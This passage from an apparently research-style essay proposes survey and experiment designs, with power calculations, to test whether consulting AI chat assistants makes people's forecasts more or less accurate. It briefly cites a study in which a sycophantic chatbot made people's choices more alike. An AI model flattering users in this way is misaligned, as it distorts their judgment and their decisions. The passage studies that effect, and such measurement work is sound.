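| Everyone learned the same relevant fact | 0.002 | 0.012 | Good for both |
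| People became more careful and made fewer random mistakes | 0.010 | 0.020 | Good for individuals, neutral for the crowd |
| People moved toward a mediocre assistant | 0.025 | 0.035 | Good for individuals, bad for the crowd |
| People moved toward a badly mistaken assistant | 0.060 | 0.070 | Bad for both |
| People with unusual views stopped answering the survey | 0.010 | 0.020 | Neither, since no belief changed |

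The last case produces the same numbers as the second, which is a reason to follow the same people over time instead of drawing a new sample each year.

Forecasts can agree more closely without being more accurate. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) had a language model make economic forecasts in the role of many different people. These forecasts varied about a hundred times less than those of human professionals but were often similarly accurate, so anyone who took the narrow range as a sign of certainty would have been badly overconfident.

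Experts are also poor at predicting whether chatbots will increase or reduce disagreement. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people's choices more alike across 30 tasks. Of the experts asked to predict the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, 82.3% had expected a different result.

### What existing data lack

The New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)* is the closest to what is needed. Every month, the New York Fed surveys about 1,200 heads of US households, each of whom stays in the panel for up to a year. It asks them for the percent chance of events such as losing a job, and to assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation. It publishes the individual answers to the main survey after nine months.

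Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017), in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations*, explain that percentages are easier to compare between people than words are, and have predicted outcomes better. Percentages also have problems, such as rounding, which Clements covers in a review of surveys of professional forecasters. Another problem is that someone who answers 50% may mean an even chance or may have no idea.

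However, the survey provides few events to score. One question, for example, is how likely US share prices are to be higher in twelve months. More than 13 years of monthly surveys have produced well over 100,000 answers to such questions, but they cover only about a dozen twelve-month periods that don't overlap.

The New York Fed has also asked its panel about AI. *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace and the Value of Access* (2026), a post on the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes questions asked in November 2025 about AI tools and training at work. Liberty Street Economics also reports that, when asked in February 2024, people who had used generative AI expected it to have worse effects on jobs and inequality than non-users did. Researchers could in principle match those answers to the same people's economic forecasts. But US share prices rose over the following year, so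 whichever group was more optimistic in February 2024 would appear more accurate.

*Can Workers Predict Job Finding and Job Loss?* (Audoly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the panel's beliefs about finding and losing jobs with actual rates from a separate government survey. The comparison shows whether workers as a group are too optimistic or too pessimistic, but researchers would have to follow the panel members to learn whether 30% of those who give themselves a 30% chance of losing their job lose it.

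The Bank of England's Inflation Attitudes Survey asks households how fast they think prices have risen and will rise. Researchers can compare the answers with actual inflation, but they need probabilities to measure calibration. *Inflation attitudes of large language models* (Anesti, Hill and Joseph, 2026) used the survey to test whether GPT-3.5 answers like a British household. Like people, the model was unusually sensitive to food prices. If current assistants share this sensitivity, they will do little to correct it in their users. But the study used an old model to simulate households and did not test its advice to them.

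Surveys of public misperceptions compare beliefs with facts. In an ECB survey, 73% of European households said that inequality had risen during the inflation surge of 2021 to 2023, but standard measures of inequality did not show this. *Worker Beliefs about Layoff Risk* (Lehner, Talesara and Wickard, 2025) comes closer to testing beliefs about uncertain events. It compared unemployed Austrians' beliefs about which firms lay people off with official records, and found large mistakes. Researchers can score surveys like these immediately, but the questions are mostly about known facts, not future events.

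Forecasting platforms have thousands of questions with known outcomes, but their users are unusually skilled, and the public record doesn't show which of them consulted an AI. The benchmark ForecastBench surveyed the general public on 200 questions drawn at random from the 1,000 it gave to AI models, and it publishes the individual forecasts. That survey dates from 2024, so it provides a baseline but doesn't show a trend.

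No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to link people's use of AI to the accuracy of their expectations. *Real-Time Inflation Expectations* (Nakazono, 2026), a study registered for August 2026, gives households and generative AI the same questions about inflation, but it doesn't compare people who use AI with people who don't.

### A panel with random encouragement

Even a survey that recorded both AI use and accuracy could mislead. Suppose people who use AI would have an average Brier score of 0.20 without it, because they follow the news more closely, while non-users score 0.23. If AI worsens its users' score to 0.21, they still score better than non-users, so AI could seem to help. AI could also seem more harmful than it is if people mostly ask an assistant about subjects they know little about.

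Random encouragement gets around this. Suppose a representative panel has 1,000 members, who each give probabilities on 20 questions a month for a year. Each month, the researchers randomly choose half of them and ask them to consult a chat assistant before answering. The others get an equally long message asking them to think the questions over without one. Some people ignore the message, so the effect of consulting an assistant is

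$$\frac{\text{Brier score of encouraged group} - \text{Brier score of other group}}{\text{share consulting AI in encouraged group} - \text{share consulting AI in other group}}.$$

If 60% of the encouraged group and 20% of the others consult an assistant, and the encouraged group's score is lower by 0.004, then consulting one improved the score by an estimated 0.004 / 0.40 = 0.010 for the people whose behavior the message changed. This assumes that the message affects forecasts only by changing who consults an assistant, so both groups need a message of the same length.

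Roughly one in four US adults use chatbots daily (Pew Research Center, 2026). Encouragement to use an assistant would barely affect them, so the message asking people to do without one, perhaps combined with a small payment, matters more for this group. Anyone who uses a search engine will find it hard to avoid AI completely.

Economists already run experiments inside surveys of expectations. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) randomly gave nearly 20,000 Americans different information about inflation. Reading the Federal Reserve's policy statement moved expectations about as much as being told only its inflation target, while a news article about its meetings moved them half as much. Most such studies don't check later whether the people whose expectations changed were more accurate.

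The results may also depend on when they are measured. In experiments across several countries, Weber, Candia and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, found that people paid more attention to inflation and became better informed about it as it rose. An assistant might therefore teach people much more about inflation when it is low than when it is high.

Comparing each person's results in months when they are encouraged to use an assistant with their results in other months controls for lasting differences in skill between people. But someone who picks up an idea from an assistant in March may still hold it in April, so part of the panel should stay in the same group all year. This kind of panel cannot detect influence that reaches both groups equally, as when a columnist repeats an assistant's forecast.

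### How many questions it takes

*NY Fed survey finds Americans more worried over future jobless levels* (Derby, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the New York Fed's panel was more convinced than at any time since April 2020 that unemployment would be higher in a year. The unemployment rate in October 2027 will determine whether all those answers were good or bad. Unemployment was so high in April 2020 that it was far lower a year later, so everyone on the panel who had expected a rise was wrong. An assistant that made half the panel more pessimistic would have appeared to harm their forecasts that month, but to improve them just before the 2008 financial crisis.

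With the Brier score, if encouragement raises a group's average forecast by $d$, that group's average score minus the other group's is $2d$ lower when the event happens than when it doesn't. Adding people to the groups doesn't reduce this $2d$ gap.

In the earlier thousand-person example, the assistant's forecast typically differed from the crowd's by 11 points. If people give that forecast a weight of 0.4, and encouragement changes the behavior of 40% of the group, the group's average shifts by 0.4 × 0.4 × 11, or about 1.8 points. The comparison then varies by 0.036 depending on the outcome, which is nine times the 0.004 effect the panel is meant to detect.

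For events with a chance of around 28% or 72%, that swing gives the difference between the groups a standard deviation of 0.016 per question. Random differences among 500 people in each group raise it to about 0.020. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\Delta$ at the usual 5% level, with a standard deviation of $s$, researchers need about

$$Q = \left(\frac{2.8\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

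unrelated questions.

| Improvement from consulting the assistant | Difference between groups | Questions needed with 1,000 people | Questions needed with unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.010 | 0.004 | 196 | 125 |
| 0.005 | 0.002 | 784 | 502 |

The first row roughly matches the gain in the example of the thousand people. The second is probably the better guess, and is close to the difference between people with and without AI in Ming's small prediction-market pilot. Asking 20 questions a month for a year would be just enough to detect a difference that size.

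These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. If the 200 questions come in groups of ten on the same subject, such as different parts of one recession, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.3, they provide only as much information as about 54 unrelated questions (200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)).

Giving people different questions lets a study detect smaller differences. If each person answers 200 questions drawn from a pool of 1,000, a study with the same number of answers can detect a difference of just under 0.003 instead of 0.004.

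Small effects are also hard to detect in real tests. Spiro calculates that his study of Metaculus forecasts would have needed about 500 questions, rather than the 179 it used, to detect an influence as small as the one he estimated. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same underlying model but different search tools on 297 scored questions. The differences between their scores were too small to distinguish from noise.

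Effects on the crowd are much harder to detect. In the example of the thousand people, heavy reliance on the assistant more than doubled the crowd's error. Even if researchers could compare that crowd with an identical one that had no AI, they would need about 3,200 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Surveys could therefore miss this kind of harm for years.

Researchers can get part of the answer without an experiment by comparing the assistant's Brier score with that of a crowd of people who haven't consulted it. If the assistant's score is better, moving everyone toward its forecasts by the same fraction can't make the crowd's score worse, even if the two share many errors. In the example, the assistant is worse than the crowd, and showing that would take about 1,400 questions. An assistant can answer that many in an afternoon, and people can divide them up.

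### Which questions to ask

Software can produce thousands of questions. One question from a ForecastBench template is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% in a month. Few people have any belief about that, so their answers would mostly reflect how they guess. A survey of public beliefs needs questions that people wonder about, and those are fewer and more closely related to each other.

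Questions about people's own lives help measure calibration because each answer has its own outcome. The European Central Bank's household survey, according to an ECB guide, asks how likely people are to lose or find a job within three months. A thousand respondents provide a thousand outcomes instead of one, though a recession would affect many of them at once. The drawback is that a chat assistant has little information about whether a particular person will be laid off.

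The wording of the questions can also skew the results. The models in Spiro's test overestimated the probability of "yes", so if most questions describe something that doesn't happen, AI users will look worse for that reason alone. Researchers could detect this bias by randomly asking half the panel whether a ceasefire will hold and the other half whether it will collapse. They should also finalize the list of questions before they see any assistant's answers, or they may choose questions on which it is unusually good or bad.

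Some of the most important beliefs concern events decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a panel that first forecast in the summer of 2025 how AI would affect society by 2040, and has since forecast again. Nobody can score those forecasts for years. ForecastBench originally scored unresolved market questions against the latest crowd price. That method would be circular here, because if the crowd had begun to follow an AI assistant, the price used as the standard would follow the assistant too.

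How people change their minds gives some information before an outcome arrives. A well-calibrated person can't know in advance which way their next revision will go. It follows that, on average over many questions,

$$\text{sum of squared revisions} = p_{\text{first}}(1-p_{\text{first}}) - p_{\text{last}}(1-p_{\text{last}}).$$

Someone whose forecast moves from 50% to 80%, then to 40% and then to 70% has squared revisions that add up to 0.34, but the right-hand side is only 0.04. One such person may have received unusual news. If most people's forecasts look like this, they are overreacting, perhaps because they get a different answer each time they ask an assistant. The test misses overconfident people who never revise their forecasts, since both sides are then zero.

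### What only AI companies can see

AI companies have records that no survey can reproduce of how often people ask about future events, how they phrase the questions, and what the assistant replied. A company could take a random sample of these conversations, remove personal details, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. It could then publish how well calibrated the assistant's everyday answers are without revealing any conversation.

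Companies can also randomly assign users to different versions of a model. If one version stated its uncertainty more clearly, a company could ask both groups for probabilities a week later and compare their answers with the outcomes. Conversation records alone wouldn't be enough, because they seldom show what people believed before or after the chat. Panel members could agree to share their AI conversations so that researchers can compare them with the beliefs those members report, though those who agree may not be typical.

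Outsiders can do part of this work without permission. Alam and colleagues collected ChatGPT's inflation forecasts in real time, and others could ask the main assistants the same ordinary questions every day and save the answers. They would have to start before the events happen, because nobody can reliably recreate in 2028 what an assistant would have told people in 2026.
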